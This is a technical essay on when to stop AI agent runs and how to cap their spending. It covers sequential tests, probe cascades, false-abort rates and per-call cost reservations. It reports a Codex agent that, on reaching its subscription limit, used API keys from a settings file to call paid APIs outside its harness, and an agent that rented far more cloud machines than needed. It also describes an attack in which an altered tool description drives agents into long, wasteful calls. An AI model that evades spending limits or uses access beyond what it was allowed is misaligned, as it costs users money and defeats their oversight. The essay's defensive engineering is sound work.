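An agent can also waste steps after it has everything it needs. *CaRT*, by Liu and colleagues, trains models to recognise when they have what they need in medical diagnosis and mathematics. In the medical task, a simulated doctor questions a simulated patient, and the trained model decides after each answer whether to stop and pass the conversation to another model for diagnosis.

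Successful conversations alone would be poor training material, because a model could learn to stop whenever a conversation is long. Liu and colleagues instead built pairs of nearly identical conversations:

1. They measured how often the diagnosing model was right after each answer, using 50 attempts each time.
2. They looked for a single answer that raised its accuracy by at least 50 percentage points, and labelled that point "stop".
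3. They replaced the last question with a less useful one, so that accuracy stayed below 30%, and labelled the new version "continue".
4. GPT-4o wrote a reason for each decision, and the model learned from the reasons as well as the labels.

The two conversations in a pair have the same length and differ only in the last question and answer, so the model has to learn which information matters.

Qwen2.5-3B trained with *CaRT* led to more correct diagnoses than a rule that stopped after a fixed number of questions, when conversations had the same average length. The untrained model did about as well as the fixed rule, and so did a model trained on ordinary examples, which had learned to stop as conversations grew longer. On skin conditions, which the training data didn't cover, *CaRT*'s advantage was smaller, but the other two models did worse than the fixed rule. In mathematics, a 1.7-billion-parameter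 model trained the same way solved more competition problems with fewer tokens.

Liu and colleagues also trained some versions to state their confidence before deciding. This helped the simpler versions slightly but did not significantly improve the full method. A model may therefore learn to stop well without producing a good probability estimate.

*CaRT* doesn't teach a model to give up on hopeless tasks, however. Liu and colleagues removed problems that the diagnosing model rarely solved even with full information, and they dropped test conversations that never produced enough information to make a correct diagnosis reasonably likely. In a hopeless task, that information never arrives, so a model trained this way might continue until it reached another limit. Any savings would come from runs in which the agent succeeds but keeps working, like many of the coding runs that Yang and colleagues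 replayed.

### When an optimistic agent asks for more

The strongest argument for self-assessment is that some reasons to stop, such as a missing password or contradictory requirements, appear only in the agent's work. A step cap does not account for them, and a progress test reacts only after several wasted attempts. The results on SWE-bench suggest that when a strong model declares a coding task impossible, it is usually right.

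Over-optimism is a serious objection to relying on an agent's forecast. The forecast matters most when a run is going to fail, and the models in *BAGEN* were slow to predict failure in those runs. An agent that always expects to finish in ten more turns will keep requesting extensions.

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models a series of nine programming contracts that each paid $1 for a success and cost $1 for a failure. Each model could complete about half of the contracts, so accepting all of them would earn nothing on average. The models accepted too many because they overestimated their chances of success, but their choices were roughly rational given those estimates.

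Failing helped some models. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half of the contracts by the fifth offer, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 barely changed its estimates, and its profits stayed near zero. In a separate test on longer coding tasks, the researchers asked for a new estimate after every tool call, and all the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked.

Newer models can err in the other direction. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked agents built on Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra how long tasks would take them, and most of the forecasts were too high. The forecasts were in minutes rather than tokens, so it isn't clear whether the models or the units explain the difference. Still, a correction factor measured on one model could make another model's forecasts worse. Agents can also stop too soon. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended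 AI research?* (2026) describes two long research projects that each ended with less than half of the API budget spent, one of them seven hours before its deadline.

The objection is much weaker if the forecast can only shorten a run. Suppose a cap of 60 steps comes from a completion table. If the agent reports at step 15 that the task is impossible, the harness can stop and save up to 45 steps. If the agent forecasts success at step 60, the harness stops anyway, because the table shows how rarely such runs succeed. Over-optimism then adds no compute beyond what it takes to ask for the forecast. If the harness instead granted extensions on request, the same optimism would remove the cap from the runs where it is most needed.

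A request for more steps can still be useful if it includes something the harness can check, such as a newly passing test. The extension then depends on the test result, and the agent's confidence adds little.

The remaining risk, false alarms, depends partly on how the question is worded. Kaddour and colleagues found that asking a reviewing agent to look for bugs in finished work, rather than to judge whether it was correct, reduced overconfidence by up to 15 percentage points. With GPT-5.2 Codex, this lowered the estimates for good and bad work equally, so the average estimate became more accurate but the agent got no better at telling good work from bad. Asking an agent to look for problems could therefore lead to both more correct stops and more false aborts.

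Before a team lets forecasts end runs, it can repeat *BAGEN*'s replay on its own recordings and count how many successful runs would have received at least one "impossible". Lu and colleagues' results are a reason to follow this with a small live trial. The team can also compare the forecasts with simpler predictions, such as the average use per turn multiplied by the number of turns left. When Lin and colleagues tried this in Warehouse, it was often about as accurate as asking the model about total spending, but less accurate for storage space. Other methods don't ask the agent for a forecast. *How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (2026) sets statistical upper bounds on a task's effort before the run starts, and some detectors read the model's internal activations during the run.

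## False-abort rates: stopping doomed runs with a known error

The harness has to use a forecast of failure, from the agent or a separate monitor, to decide whether to stop the run, usually after every turn. Suppose each check wrongly stops 2% of the good runs it examines. If the harness checks 20 times and the errors are independent, a good run survives every check with probability 0.98^20, or 67%, so the harness stops about 33% of the runs that would have succeeded.

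The true loss can range from 2% of good runs, if all 20 checks flag the same ones, to 40%, if each check flags different ones. Because errors can accumulate across checks, the false-abort rates per forecast in *BAGEN* understated the losses per run. *Who Drifted* (2026) measured the same effect in software that watches a stream of evaluation scores for changes. A standard test with a nominal error rate of 5%, repeated at every new score, raised a false alarm in 67% of the unchanged streams on one dataset and 75% on another.

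One remedy is to divide the allowed loss among the checks. To lose at most 1% of good runs over 20 checks, a team can let each check wrongly stop 0.05% of them. This always works, because the total loss can't exceed the sum of the losses from each check, but it makes the checks far too cautious if their errors overlap. Verifying a rate as low as 0.05% would also take thousands of successful runs. A better approach is to set one error rate for the whole run, using success recall, the share of would-be successful runs that survive every check.

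### Adding up the evidence

Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, gave the classical solution, the sequential probability ratio test. Instead of making a fresh decision at each check, the test keeps a running total of the evidence. Each step adds:

ln(P(what happened, in a doomed run) / P(what happened, in a healthy run))

Let *α* be the share of healthy runs the team is willing to stop, and *β* the share of doomed runs it is willing to miss. The test classifies the run as doomed when the sum reaches ln((1 − *β*) / *α*), and as healthy when it falls to ln(*β* / (1 − *α*)). With 1% false aborts and 10% missed failures, the upper threshold is ln 90, or about 4.5, and the lower is about −2.3.

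Suppose 10% of steps cause an error in healthy runs and 30% do in doomed runs. An error is three times as likely in a doomed run, so each one adds ln 3, or 1.10, to the sum. A step without an error adds ln(0.7 / 0.9), or −0.25. Four errors in a row bring the sum to 4.4, which is too low to stop the run, and a fifth brings it to 5.5, which stops it. If four steps without errors come between the five errors, the sum ends just below the threshold, and it takes a sixth error to stop the run.

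Ten good steps in a row reach the lower threshold, and Wald's test then stops checking. This suits a batch of factory parts, whose quality is fixed, but an agent can do well for ten turns and get stuck on the fiftieth. A harness can remove the lower threshold and raise the upper one slightly, to ln(1 / *α*), which is 4.6 for a 1% false-abort rate. The rate then holds however many times the harness checks.

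The reason is easier to see with the ratio itself than with its logarithm. The ratio starts at 1, triples after an error and falls to 7/9 of its value after a good step. In a healthy run, each step multiplies it by an average of 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 7/9 = 1, as in a fair bet. A gambler who starts with $1, makes only fair bets and can't borrow has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching $100. Likewise, the ratio reaches 100 in at most 1% of healthy runs. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) uses this property to test AI systems repeatedly without inflating the error rate.

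The drawback is delay. In a doomed run the sum rises by only 0.15 a step on average, so it takes about 30 steps to reach 4.6. If doomed runs had errors on half of their steps, it would take about nine.

A long healthy stretch also slows the test's response to later errors. After 100 typical healthy steps, the sum is around −11.6, and stopping the run would then take 15 errors in a row. Cumulative-sum alarms, which *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) applies to records of agents' steps, avoid this delay by never letting the sum fall below zero. The failure bucket described earlier works the same way, since it can't fill beyond its capacity. In the bucket's units, an error here would remove 1 and a good step would restore 0.23. But each return to zero gives the sum another chance to cross the threshold, so a long enough healthy run will eventually be stopped by accident.

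### When the probabilities are estimates

Adding up the steps like this assumes that the 10% and 30% are known and that the steps are independent, which they aren't in real runs. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), people labelled every step of 2,620 runs as correct or incorrect, and the agents recovered from their first mistake in only 30.5% of runs, so one error often affects everything after it. Five errors from a single outage would cross the threshold even though, as with retries, they are roughly one piece of evidence.

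Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, remove the need for independence by comparing whole histories. A second model, the verifier, scores the agent's work after each step. For each step number, a simple statistical model uses all the scores so far to estimate the chance of success, *g*. If *π* is the overall success rate, the likelihood ratio is:

*M* = ((1 − *g*) / *g*) × (*π* / (1 − *π*))

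For example, if 60% of runs succeed and *g* has fallen to 20%, *M* is 4 × 1.5 = 6. This history is six times as likely in a run that will fail as in one that will succeed.

Since *M* is now an estimate, the fair-bet argument no longer guarantees the error rate. A version of the 1/*α* threshold exceeded its permitted false-alarm rate on two of the three datasets that Sadhuka and colleagues present in detail. They instead take a separate set of successful runs, record the highest value *M* reached in each, and set the threshold above nearly all of these maximums. Because each run contributes only one number, however many checks it had, the error rate doesn't depend on how the steps are related or how good the estimates are, and poor estimates only make the test miss more failures.

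On a set of mathematics problems, the method cut token use by 16%, but the share of problems solved fell from 57% to 49%. For every 100 problems, it saved as many tokens as 16 average runs use and lost eight successes, so it is worthwhile only if a success is worth less than the tokens used in about two average runs.

The likelihood ratio may also be unnecessary. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) calibrated one threshold directly on a verifier's score, again counting a false alarm anywhere in the sequence as one error. On mathematical reasoning and harmful conversations, this was competitive with *E-valuator* and raised alarms earlier. Sadhuka and colleagues found a similar threshold much weaker on their tasks, so a team should probably try the threshold first and compare it with the likelihood ratio. The quality of the score mattered more than the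 choice of method. At a false-alarm rate near 30%, a trained verifier caught over 90% of wrong solutions, while the probabilities the model assigned to its own words caught about 50%.

### A cascade of probes

In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) look for a better signal inside the model. As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called hidden states. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of these numbers and converts it into an estimated chance of failure. Ruan and colleagues put a probe at each of the first six rounds of a run and stop the run if any probe's estimate exceeds that round's threshold.

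They set the thresholds in four steps, using different tasks for calibration, selection and testing:

1. Each round gets a recall budget, the share of successful runs that it must let through. The options range from 85% to 100%.
2. For each budget, the method finds the strictest threshold that the calibration runs support with 95% confidence. It uses an exact binomial bound, so a small sample produces a cautious threshold.
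3. The method tries all 46,656 combinations of budgets on the selection runs. It keeps those whose success recall over the whole run is at least two percentage points above the target, and picks the one that saves the most tokens.
4. If no combination qualifies, the method stops nothing.

The joint search in step 3 handles the multiple-check problem by measuring the overlap between rounds instead of assuming it. It also sets strict thresholds where the probes are informative. Giving every round the same budget saved 0% to 8.3% of tokens at a 90% recall target.

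The experiments covered two environments and three small models, with 800 runs for each combination. In TextCraft, the agent has to make an item by following recipes with several steps, and in WebShop it has to find and buy a product in a simulated shop. The savings in the table are shares of all generated tokens, including those in successful runs.

| Environment | Model | One check, 90% recall | Cascade, 90% recall | Cascade, 95% recall |
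|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextCraft | Qwen-2.5-7B | 40.1% | 60.2% | 45.0% |
| TextCraft | Llama-3.2-3B | 22.0% | 34.7% | 17.2% |
| TextCraft | Qwen3-1.7B | 29.9% | 47.3% | 26.8% |
| WebShop | Qwen-2.5-7B | 19.2% | 35.9% | 20.6% |
| WebShop | Llama-3.2-3B | 2.8% | 24.7% | 13.6% |
| WebShop | Qwen3-1.7B | 8.3% | 54.9% | 41.5% |

These figures use hidden states together with observable behaviour, such as output length and error messages, but the probes alone did about as well. Behaviour alone was weaker. For Qwen3-1.7B on WebShop at 95% recall, it saved 9.9% of tokens, compared with 41.6% for the probes.

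The right recall target depends on what a success is worth. Suppose half of all runs succeed. In the best case in the table, the 90% target saves the equivalent of 60 average runs in every 100 and loses five successes, while the 95% target saves 45 and loses 2.5. The 95% target is better if a success is worth more than about six average runs. Even a 97% target, which saved 31.6% in this case, loses more than it saves if a success is worth more than about 21 average runs.

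Average recall stayed close to its target, but individual results varied. When Ruan and colleagues repeated the TextCraft experiment with Qwen-2.5-7B on 20 random splits of the tasks, recall fell below the target in up to 4 splits, or up to 12 without the two-point margin. A team deploys only one cascade, so it could get one whose recall is below the target.

The abstention rule worked as intended in a harder test on simulated household tasks. Qwen3-1.7B succeeded in only 106 of 477 attempts, which left few successes for calibration. At a 95% target, the cascade saved just 2.4% of tokens and kept 97.4% of the successes.

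### How many successful runs a guarantee takes

After choosing a cascade, a team can certify it by running it on new data without changing anything. The sample size comes from the same calculation that showed how many runs without a success rule out a given completion rate. If the runs are independent and the cascade spares every successful one, certifying a success recall of *r* with 95% confidence takes *n* successful runs, where:

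*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln *r*

Only successful runs count, because a failed run can't be falsely aborted. The last column shows the same binomial calculation for a test in which the cascade stops one successful run.

| Recall to certify | Successful runs needed with no false aborts | With one false abort |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 98% | 149 | 236 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |

Better probes cannot reduce these numbers, which are also minimums. A good cascade will often fail a test of the minimum size. If its true recall is 99%, it has only a 22% chance of sparing all 149 runs, so a team that wants to certify 98% recall should plan for several times as many runs.

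Collecting the runs can use many tokens because each has to continue to its natural end. If 40% of runs succeed, a team needs about 373 attempts to get 149 successes. If it makes these attempts only for certification and the cascade saves 45% of tokens, it takes about 830 later runs to save as many tokens as the attempts used. Certification uses few extra tokens if the team needed the runs anyway. Repeated runs of a few tasks are weaker evidence than the formula implies because they aren't independent.

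A weaker guarantee needs less data. Schirmer and colleagues describe a threshold that keeps the false-alarm rate below its limit on average over possible calibration sets, though any particular threshold may do worse than the average. For a 1% limit, this takes at least 99 successful runs instead of 299. When Ruan and colleagues tried a threshold of this type at a single round with a 95% target, mean recall was 93.3% for one model and 94.0% for another.

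### Hard tasks or failing runs

A probe that predicts failure in the first round may only be detecting that the task is hard. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two software issues that one agent attempted ten times each. The agent solved one issue nine times and the other once. A predictor that uses only these success rates will rank a random successful run above a random failed one 90% of the time. When both runs are on the same issue, it does no better than chance (50%).

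They then tested probes on two open models, with ten attempts at each of 500 software issues. When they compared only runs on the same issue, the probes averaged 51% over the first ten turns. This rules out a strong signal but not a small one. Ruan and colleagues kept their training and test tasks separate, but that doesn't resolve the problem, because a probe can still detect that an unfamiliar task is hard.

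This affects which successes the team loses, but it doesn't invalidate the savings or the recall guarantee, since stopping a hopeless task saves tokens whatever the reason. Suppose 90 of 100 successes come from easy tasks and 10 from hard ones. A rule that stops every hard task and no easy ones has a success recall of 90%, but its recall on hard tasks is zero. A team should therefore measure recall separately for each type of task. It may also help to choose tasks before starting them. When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed recorded runs under a fixed token budget, choosing tasks using another model's success rates solved 162 tasks, compared with 53 when the agent took them in turn. In a similar replay, adding early aborts didn't increase the number solved. They estimate that early aborts would help only if the monitor ranked runs on the same task correctly about 84% to 93% of the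 time.

Many failing runs aren't doomed at the start. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) restarted 60 failed coding runs from saved points to find the step at which each had lost its chance of success. That step came 27% of the way through the typical run. It was among the first five steps in nine runs and the last step in another nine.

Labelling the early steps of a failed run as failures gives a monitor bad training data. In *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026), monitors trained that way wrongly stopped 87% to 93% of successful runs at one common threshold. Labelling steps as failures only from the key mistake onwards reduced this to about 28%, which is still far too high for most uses.

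Monitors do better if they wait before raising an alarm. In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to read the agent's recent steps and raise no alarm during the first 20. Its training included pairs of successful and failed runs on the same issue, to help it tell bad runs from hard tasks. With a 5% false-abort target, it saved 14.6% to 20.4% of tokens across four larger models. The largest saving was for Qwen3.6-27B, where a rule based only on the number of steps saved 11.4%. Qwen3.6-27B solves about 66% of the issues, so the monitor loses about 3.3 successes in every 100 runs and is worth using only if a success is worth less than the tokens used in about six average runs.

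Waiting until halfway through a run may not be enough to predict failure on research tasks. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested models of up to a trillion parameters on difficult web searches in *Last Step Matters*. Halfway through a run, none of the confidence signals separated success from failure more than 60% of the time on average. At the end, the agent's stated confidence did so 85% of the time. Agents often abandoned one line of search for another, so their confidence in the old one was a poor guide to the result. In coding tasks, where earlier changes persist, stated confidence separated success from failure 66% to 78% of the time by the halfway point.

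### What voids the guarantee

A certified recall applies only to runs like those in the certification sample. If the agent switches models, Ruan and colleagues' probes need retraining, because they read hidden states specific to the old model. Most commercial providers don't give customers access to hidden states. A monitor that reads text is easier to transfer to a new model. Wang and colleagues trained theirs on one model's runs and used it unchanged on three others, including Gemini 3 Flash, but they still had to recalibrate its thresholds for each.

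A threshold can fail just as badly on new tasks. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) set a threshold for robot-control models so that 10% of readings would exceed it, but on a different set of tasks, 39% did. Even on the original tasks, the controller's interventions changed the readings that followed, which broke the 10% guarantee. An agent harness has the same problem if it sends warnings during live runs but sent none during calibration.

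Results from small models are a poor guide to large ones. Ruan and colleagues tested models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, in runs of at most 20 rounds. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared 17 models and found that failures were harder to predict in the more capable ones. Their predictor ranked runs on the same task correctly 83% of the time with the weakest model, but only 44% and 49% with the two strongest. I would therefore treat the 60% saving as evidence that the calibration method works, not as a forecast for a frontier coding agent.

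A team should recalibrate whenever it changes the model, the prompt or the tools. For gradual changes in the tasks, *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026), which studies checks on agents' tool calls, suggests measuring how far recent data have moved from the calibration data and recalibrating when the shift nears the size at which the old threshold would exceed its error limit. In the paper's experiments, violations under a fixed threshold grew with the size of the shift, while regular recalibration kept them near 0.3%.

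### Letting some flagged runs finish

As with retry limits and step caps, the logs can't show whether the stopped runs would have succeeded, so the harness has to let some flagged runs continue. It has to choose them at random, because if engineers pick the runs that look promising, the estimated false-abort rate will be too high.

Suppose the rule flags 300 of 1,000 runs, and the harness lets 30 of the flagged runs continue. If 3 of those succeed, about 10% of all flagged runs, or 30 of the 300, would have succeeded. If 470 of the 700 unflagged runs also succeed, success recall is 470 / 500, or 94%. Because the sample is small, the 95% interval runs from about 86% to 99%, but it narrows as more runs accumulate. Letting a tenth of flagged runs continue gives up roughly a tenth of the savings.

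*ESPO* (2026) checked its aborts against full runs while training a model with early stopping. On average, 2.7% of the runs in each batch were stopped but would have reached a correct answer. That may be acceptable in training, where a lost success means only slightly less data, but less so in a live run, where a customer may be waiting for the result.

The continued runs also provide new calibration data, including runs that were flagged but succeeded, which would otherwise be missing. But a team that checks the estimated false-abort rate every morning and recalibrates whenever it seems too high recreates the multiple-check problem for the whole system. To avoid this, the team can either set review dates in advance or use a likelihood-ratio test that allows for repeated checks.

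## Spending ceilings across runs and teams of agents

Even a calibrated monitor misses some runs that will fail, and its guarantee no longer holds when the model or the tasks change. A spending ceiling limits the damage in those cases, even from faults that nobody anticipated, because it depends only on the total used. However, it also stops a run that would have succeeded with slightly more spending.

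Two common billing features, alerts and automatic top-ups, are easy to mistake for ceilings. An alert notifies someone when spending passes a threshold, but the spending continues until that person acts. A prepaid balance of $100 works as a ceiling because the provider refuses calls once the balance is empty. An automatic top-up removes that ceiling by charging the customer's card whenever the balance runs low, so the agent can keep spending until the card is declined.

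A customer can't tell from the word "budget" in a billing console which of these they have. Tom's Hardware's *Google Cloud customer wakes up to $18,000+ bill despite $7 budget* describes charges that built up overnight and exceeded both the budget and a $1,400 spending cap. The cause was a stolen key, but the budget wouldn't have stopped a runaway agent either. A team can find out what a provider's limit does by setting it to a dollar or two and running a test program until it reaches the limit.

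### Money, tokens, time and tool calls

A ceiling can use several units, and each misses something.

| Unit | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Any use with a known price, including a switch to a more expensive model | Charges that appear late or go to another account |
| Tokens | Long conversations and loops of model calls | Paid tools, rented machines and differences in price between models |
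| Time | Hanging calls and runs that wait forever | Fast spending, or many agents working in parallel |
| Tool calls | Bursts of small requests that could overload a service | A single call that buys something expensive |

Money is the best main unit for a ceiling because it covers the most kinds of use, but the harness often has to calculate it from token counts and a price list that may be out of date. A token ceiling avoids that problem and also suits anyone who runs a model on their own hardware, where calls have no price. Time and tool calls work better as secondary limits.

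### The ledger agent

Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, describes a case of rapid spending from *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Mandiant, Google's security consultancy. A financial-services company used an agent to reconcile errors in its accounting ledger. The agent came across a corrupted null, a marker for a missing value, and its tool for formatting the record failed. The agent then tried one correction after another. In under an hour, it made more than 15,000 expensive API calls, disrupted live transactions and ran up a bill of about $50,000. Pogorelec (2026), in *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*, gives the same total.

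No attacker was involved. A retry limit on the formatting tool might have ended the loop, but only if the harness counted the later attempts as failures. A two-hour time limit would have had no effect.

The agent made about 250 calls a minute at about $3.33 each, or about $830 a minute. A $40 ceiling with up-to-date spending records would have stopped it after 12 calls, or about three seconds. If an alert had arrived 30 minutes late, the agent would have spent another $25,000 before anyone could respond.

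In general, if an agent spends at a rate *r* and the stop takes effect a time *d* after the spending reaches the limit, then:

overshoot = *r* × *d*

The delay *d* has three parts: the time before a charge shows up in the total, the wait until the next check of that total, and the time it takes to act. For an alert, the last part includes the time before a person reads it. Moving the alert threshold doesn't change the overshoot, *r* × *d*. A team that can afford to lose *M* dollars in total has to set the limit at *M* − *r* × *d* or lower, and if *r* × *d* is larger than *M*, no limit can keep the loss within *M*.

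Cloud billing data is often too slow for this purpose. AWS updates its Budgets data up to three times a day, typically 8 to 12 hours apart, and sends alerts on the same schedule. The ledger agent would probably have finished its whole hour of spending between two updates.

### Rented machines and the DN42 bill

Slow spending can also become expensive if it goes unnoticed for long enough. InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026) describes a May 2026 case documented by the network engineer Lan Tian. An operator gave an agent full access to an AWS account and asked it to scan DN42, a small network run by hobbyists. The agent rented five large machines, along with load balancers and other services, then duplicated the whole setup several times. The operator noticed a day later, when AWS charged the card $6,531.30. AWS later reduced the bill to $1,894.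 Community members estimated that a $5-a-month server could have done the job.

The cost came from the machines, so a ceiling on tokens or model calls would not have limited it. If the charges built up evenly over the day, the agent's setup was costing about $4.50 a minute, less than a hundredth of the ledger agent's rate. The table shows how much each agent would spend during delays of different lengths if its rate stayed constant.

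| Delay | Ledger agent | DN42 agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | $14 | $0.08 |
| 1 minute | $830 | $4.50 |
| 30 minutes | $25,000 | $136 |
| 8 hours | $400,000 | $2,180 |
| 24 hours | $1.2 million | $6,530 |

Tobias Schmidt, an AWS consultant quoted by InfoQ, recommends two controls. Blocking large machine types in the agent's account lowers *r*. An alert on the launch of a large machine lowers *d*, because AWS records the launch within minutes but may not show its cost until the next day. A team that has to rely on billing data that is 12 hours old and can tolerate $500 of overshoot must keep the account's maximum spending rate below about $42 an hour.

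Rented machines keep costing money after the agent stops, so a spending ceiling should count the whole commitment upfront. If a machine costs $2 an hour and deletes itself after 24 hours, the harness should deduct $48 from the budget when the agent requests it, and return the unused part if the machine shuts down early. The harness should refuse a request for a machine with no automatic end date, because its total cost has no upper limit.

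### Reserving the cost before each call

For model calls, the harness can remove nearly all of the delay by tracking spending itself. The simplest method, which LiteLLM uses for its session budgets, is to add the cost of each successful call to a running total and check the total before the next call. The last permitted call can still take the total over the limit. LiteLLM's sample error message shows spending of $5.0032 against a session limit of $5.00.

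Checking the total before each call and adding the call's cost afterward is harmless if the agent makes one call at a time. But if an agent has spent $4.90 of its $5 limit and sends 50 calls at once, each costing up to $0.40, all 50 pass the check because none of their costs has been added yet. The total could then reach $24.90.

The remedy is to reserve the highest possible cost of a call before sending it. Let *L* be the ceiling, *S* the cost of finished calls, *R* the amount reserved for calls in progress, and *m* the most that the new call could cost. The harness sends the call only if:

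*S* + *R* + *m* ≤ *L*

For a model call, *m* is the number of input tokens times their price, plus the maximum number of output tokens times their price. With 30,000 input tokens at $3 per million and at most 8,000 output tokens at $15 per million, *m* is $0.09 + $0.12 = $0.21. If the model writes only 1,000 tokens, the call costs $0.105, and the harness releases the remaining $0.105 of the reservation.

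The sum can't exceed *L* as long as each *m* is a true maximum and the check and the reservation are a single operation. If they were separate operations, two simultaneous calls could reserve the same money.

Reservations can block calls that the budget could have covered. Suppose the agent in this example has spent $4.50 of its $5 and wants to make three calls. The first two reserve a total of $0.42, so the third doesn't fit. But the first two end up costing $0.105 each, which leaves $0.29, enough for the third. The harness should make a call wait while others are in progress, and end the run only if the call still doesn't fit after the others have finished.

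When a call times out, the provider may still charge for it, so the harness should keep the reservation until it can confirm the cost. Each retry needs its own reservation. Paid tools can use the same accounts if they have a maximum price per call, but a tool without one needs a separate spending limit set with its supplier.

### A Codex session that switched accounts

A reservation only works for calls that go through the harness. *My codex session hit its subscription limit* (2026), a first-hand account on OpenAI's developer forum, describes an agent that made calls outside it. The user had given Codex a "keep going until done" goal. When the session reached the subscription's usage limit, the agent wrote a program that called OpenAI's pay-per-use API, using keys from a settings file.

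On 19 July 2026 this program made 1,917 requests and used 62.2 million tokens, costing about $453. OpenAI automatically charged the user's card three times. The bill for July came to $812.47, although the user had set a spending limit of $600 for the organisation. The program could also switch to Google's Gemini, so both companies charged the user.

The subscription limit worked as intended, but it covered only one of the ways the agent could buy model calls. The average request cost about 24 cents, so a per-call ceiling wouldn't have helped either. The requests didn't appear in Codex's own log because separate Python processes had sent them. The user found them on the billing dashboard.

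For these reasons, the ceiling should apply to the keys and accounts through which agents spend money. AWS's *AGENTCOST07-BP01 Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs* also advises enforcing cost limits outside the agent's control loop. LiteLLM can reject any model call from an agent that lacks a session label, and it applies the agent's budget across all of the agent's keys. But the budget covers only keys that LiteLLM issues. An agent that can read a provider key can bypass LiteLLM, so the agent's environment should contain only keys that the ceiling covers.

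The automatic recharges increased the loss. A team that needs them can still cap spending by limiting how many occur each month. With a $50 balance and at most two $50 recharges a month, an agent can spend at most $150 in a month, as long as the provider stops calls promptly when the balance runs out.

### Dividing one budget among many agents

A cap on each run doesn't limit what a team of agents spends in total. If a parent agent splits a job into 800 child tasks that cost $95 each, the bill is $76,000, but a cap of $100 per task stops none of them. Each child behaves normally, and the bill is high because the parent chose to start 800 tasks.

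A divided budget prevents this. The whole job has one budget, *B*, and the parent has to pay for each child out of it:

parent's own spending + total granted to children ≤ *B*

Each grant is a reservation on a larger scale. When a child finishes, the parent gets back whatever the child didn't spend. A child that starts its own children pays for them from its own grant, so the total never exceeds *B*, however many agents there are. With a budget of $1,000, the parent in the example could afford ten of the $95 tasks. The eleventh grant would exceed the remaining budget, showing that the plan was too expensive before the agents could spend more than $1,000.

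Dividing a budget among child agents can cause false aborts. Suppose ten children share $100, and eight of them need $5 each while the other two need $25 each. The budget covers the $90 total, but an equal split gives each child only $10, so the two that need $25 are halted before they finish.

| How the parent divides $100 | If all ten are healthy | If one of the $5 children runs away |
|---|---|---|
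| $10 for each child | Two false aborts | Two false aborts; the runaway costs $10 |
| One shared pool | All finish | The runaway can take everything that the others haven't yet spent |
| $6 each, plus a shared reserve of $40, with at most $25 per child | All finish | At least one false abort; the runaway costs $25 |

The third method is a reasonable compromise when the children's needs are hard to predict. The parent should reserve a child's full extension before granting it. Otherwise, if the two expensive children drew on the reserve a dollar at a time after a runaway child had depleted it, both might run out just before finishing. As with extensions to a step cap, approval should depend on evidence the harness can check.

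A cruder protection is to limit how many agents each agent may start and how many levels the chain may extend below the first. With limits of ten agents and three levels, there can be 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,111 agents. If each has a cap of $100, they could spend $111,100 in total. Allowing only one level reduces this to 11 agents and $1,100.

These limits are still useful alongside a divided budget, which caps the total but can leave each agent with too little to do anything. A $100 budget split evenly among 1,000 agents gives each ten cents. A minimum grant prevents this, because the harness starts a child agent only if it can give it what a successful child usually costs. The number of agents running at once still needs its own limit, to prevent retry storms at the model provider.

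### When a tool inflates the cost

The cases so far were accidents or thefts, but someone can also deliberately make an agent overspend. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Max Tokens*, studied agents that use tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to outside tools. They changed only the text that a tool shows to the agent. The altered tool led the agent through a long series of pointless, wordy calls before returning the normal result.

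They tested this with six models on 464 single-tool queries from two benchmarks. In the worst case, Mistral Large wrote an average of 57,255 tokens per query instead of 87, or 658 times as many. In the mildest case, the model wrote about 66 times as many. Depending on the model and the benchmark, the agent overspent and still completed the task on 76% to 96% of queries, compared with a completion rate of 84% to 100% with the unaltered tools.

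The answers were usually correct, so a check of the final result would have found nothing wrong. Two safety classifiers that read the whole run flagged fewer than 3% of cases, and so did the models when asked to judge their own behaviour. The attack also roughly halved the speed of other work on the same machines, so a tight time limit on that work could abort healthy runs.

Limiting the length of a single model reply doesn't stop this attack, because the cost is spread over many replies. Ceilings on the tokens, money or tool calls used in a whole run limit the loss. But Zhou and colleagues found that most models still overspent and completed their tasks under tight ceilings, because the attack adapted to use as much of the allowance as possible.

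The ceiling's size matters more here than its unit. At $10 per million output tokens, the 57,255 tokens cost about 57 cents. A ceiling of $5 per run, which might suit a coding task, would never stop such a query. Yet 10,000 such queries would cost $5,700 instead of $9. A ceiling of 1,000 output tokens per query would limit the increase to a factor of about 11. A team therefore needs separate ceilings for cheap and expensive tasks. It can also compare the average cost of a run with and without each tool, which would reveal an increase of this size after a few dozen runs.

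The experiments used simulated tools and simple tasks, so the multiples may not apply to long coding runs. An extra 57,000 tokens would hardly be noticeable in a task that normally uses a million. But the method could also add the same waste at many points in a long run, where normal variation in cost would make it harder to detect.

### Choosing the amounts

The ceiling for a single run should be high enough that nearly all successful runs finish without reaching it, and low enough that the team can afford to lose that amount plus any overshoot. The cost-benefit step cap usually stops a run earlier, so the ceiling only has to limit the loss when the step cap fails or doesn't apply.

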